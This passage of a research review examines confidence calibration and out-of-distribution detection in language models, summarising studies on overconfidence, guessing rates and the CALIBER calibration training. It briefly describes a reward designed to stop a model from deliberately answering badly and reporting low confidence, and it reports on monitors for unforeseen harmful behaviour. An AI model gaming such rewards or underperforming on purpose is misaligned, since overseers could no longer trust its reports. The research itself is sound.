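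A developer without OOD examples can choose a threshold from the reference texts, for instance one that flags the farthest 5% of them. In the nine-feature example, if the features are Gaussian, that threshold catches only about 1% of the OOD texts, while flagging 5% of all texts at random would catch about 5% of them. The developer can't tell this from the reference data, where the false-alarm rate is 5% as planned.

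Reversing the score would help with hate speech but hurt with spam and jailbreaks, where OOD texts did tend to be farther away. When Saghir used labelled validation texts to choose the direction for each task, the average AUROC over four tasks rose from 0.575 to 0.625, but the detector was supposed to work without such texts.

Rankings were also backward in a test with ironic tweets (AUROC 0.435) and, weakly, in one with toxic comments (0.467). But in ten other evaluations, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

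### Confidence exceeds accuracy on hard questions

A chatbot user can also ask it how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements are accurate. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For multiple-choice questions, each model had to state a probability for every option.

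The models' average confidence in the preferred answer was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right. The gap varied with difficulty. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, the models tended to be overconfident. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, almost all were underconfident. The average gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an easier mix could shrink or reverse it.

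Difficulty is hard to isolate when questions also differ in other ways, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which only difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. Average confidence rose too little as the margin widened, from 34.2% at one year to 80.5% at 20 years, while the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

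Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 53.4%, close to its average probability of being right, 53.8%. Claude Haiku 3 had a similar average probability of being right, 53.0%, but its average confidence was 79.8%.

LifeEval also separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. The one-year question is hard because lifespans vary, and more training data would not change that. The easy and hard versions of a question differ by only one number, so a detector that compares prompts with a reference set would probably score them similarly. Yet confidence was too low on the easy version and much too high on the hard one.

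### The same answer from the model and from the user

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either in the model's part of the conversation, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message.

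They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the model judges the answer, a stated percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher each figure was for the model's "own" answer on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Measure of confidence | Confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
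|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 |

The experimenters presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three of every four of these answers were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them. The effect could be smaller in normal use. On a version of the same questions without listed options, the effect was 7.5 to 19.6 points.

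Even so, the question and answer are the same in both versions, so the answer is equally likely to be right. A 20-point difference in confidence can only come from the form of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Most of the miscalibration comes from an earlier stage, when developers train the model to follow instructions. Before that training, the probabilities the model gives to the answer options are fairly accurate. The training raised ECE on MMLU by an average of 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7, though accuracy also rose slightly at each step. Temperature scaling could correct this kind of average overconfidence on familiar questions, but it would have the same problem with unfamiliar questions as it has with corrupted images.

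### Training on mathematics and testing on trivia

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained to state accurate confidence on one kind of question also does so on others. The model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training target is the share of several attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

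The reward for each estimate p is 1 minus its squared distance from the target. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected squared distance is

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. A separate reward for right answers keeps it from answering badly on purpose and reporting low confidence.

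Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on new problems of the same kind and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). ECEs are in percentage points, and AUROCs are for right versus wrong answers within each set. "Before" means before this training, and accuracy was measured after it.

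| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 20.8 | 2.8 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 41.9 | 9.3 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 27.6 | 8.2 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 72.0 | 29.6 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 13.7 | 2.2 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 24.8 | 2.5 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
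| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 29.8 | 11.1 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88.7 | 39.9 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Much of the improvement carried over to questions that have little to do with mathematics, which is better than the experiments with images might lead one to expect. But calibration was still worse on the new sets in almost every case. It was worst on SimpleQA, where the models were nearly always wrong and far too confident.

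On GPQA, the 7B model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones did not change. The model had learned to be less confident about such questions in general. A simplified version of another method, which elicits confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 2.3 with the 30B model on mathematics problems, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance.

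Training for right answers alone worsened calibration, raising the 30B model's ECE on GPQA from 24.8 to 40.0 points. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE also rose on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, for example from 11.1 to 25.6 points for the 30B model on TriviaQA.

These methods need questions with known answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, try to calibrate confidence without known answers. They have a model answer each question twice and record whether the answers agree. From many such pairs they learn to predict how often a given answer would recur, and they report that prediction as the confidence. This improved calibration substantially in tests with nine models and five sets of questions.

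Their mathematical guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. The calibration error is at most the error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. Adding unlabelled questions reduces the prediction error but not the gap. If a model's answers to some kind of question recur 80% of the time but are right 60% of the time, a perfect predictor of agreement is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and labelled answers are needed to detect this.

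### How often models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions and gives each model one attempt at each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its main measure of guessing is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

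The rates of leading models in late 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October, the same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Gemini figures are for models set to high effort, where effort controls how long a model reasons. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls to 4%.

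In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 86% for GPT-5.5, even though the model then had the highest accuracy, at 57%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the April and autumn figures are not directly comparable.

A low rate does not prove that a model knows much, because a model can get one by declining almost every question. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. A model with a high rate can also give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

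These differences come from the models, not the questions, so a detector that compared each question with one shared reference set could not detect them.

### Whether an unfamiliar prompt means a wrong answer

None of these studies of confidence and guessing tests whether an OOD score can predict if an answer is right, and the tests of AP-OOD and of Saghir's features do not check the model's answers. Ren, Luo and colleagues came closest, using their OOD score for what they call selective generation, in which a model under distribution shift outputs its better summaries and translations and withholds the poor ones. This uses the score to judge which outputs to trust, but only for single-task models whose outputs are better or worse rather than right or wrong, not for chatbots that answer factual questions.

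In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added OOD detectors to a trained safety classifier. The combination caught 45% of unforeseen harmful behaviour, up from 39% for the classifier alone, at the risk of more false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations.

The CALIBER results allow a rough estimate of how well a detector of unfamiliar prompts would predict errors on factual questions. Suppose a perfect detector flags every question that is not mathematics, and the 7B model receives equal numbers of mathematics problems and questions from one other set. The flag's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is then 0.59 if the other set is TriviaQA, 0.70 if it is GPQA and 0.88 if it is SimpleQA. The flag is a better warning when the model does worse on the unfamiliar questions.

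Every TriviaQA question gets the same flag, so the flag cannot distinguish the 37% of answers that are wrong from those that are right. On these questions, the trained model's confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 81% of the time.
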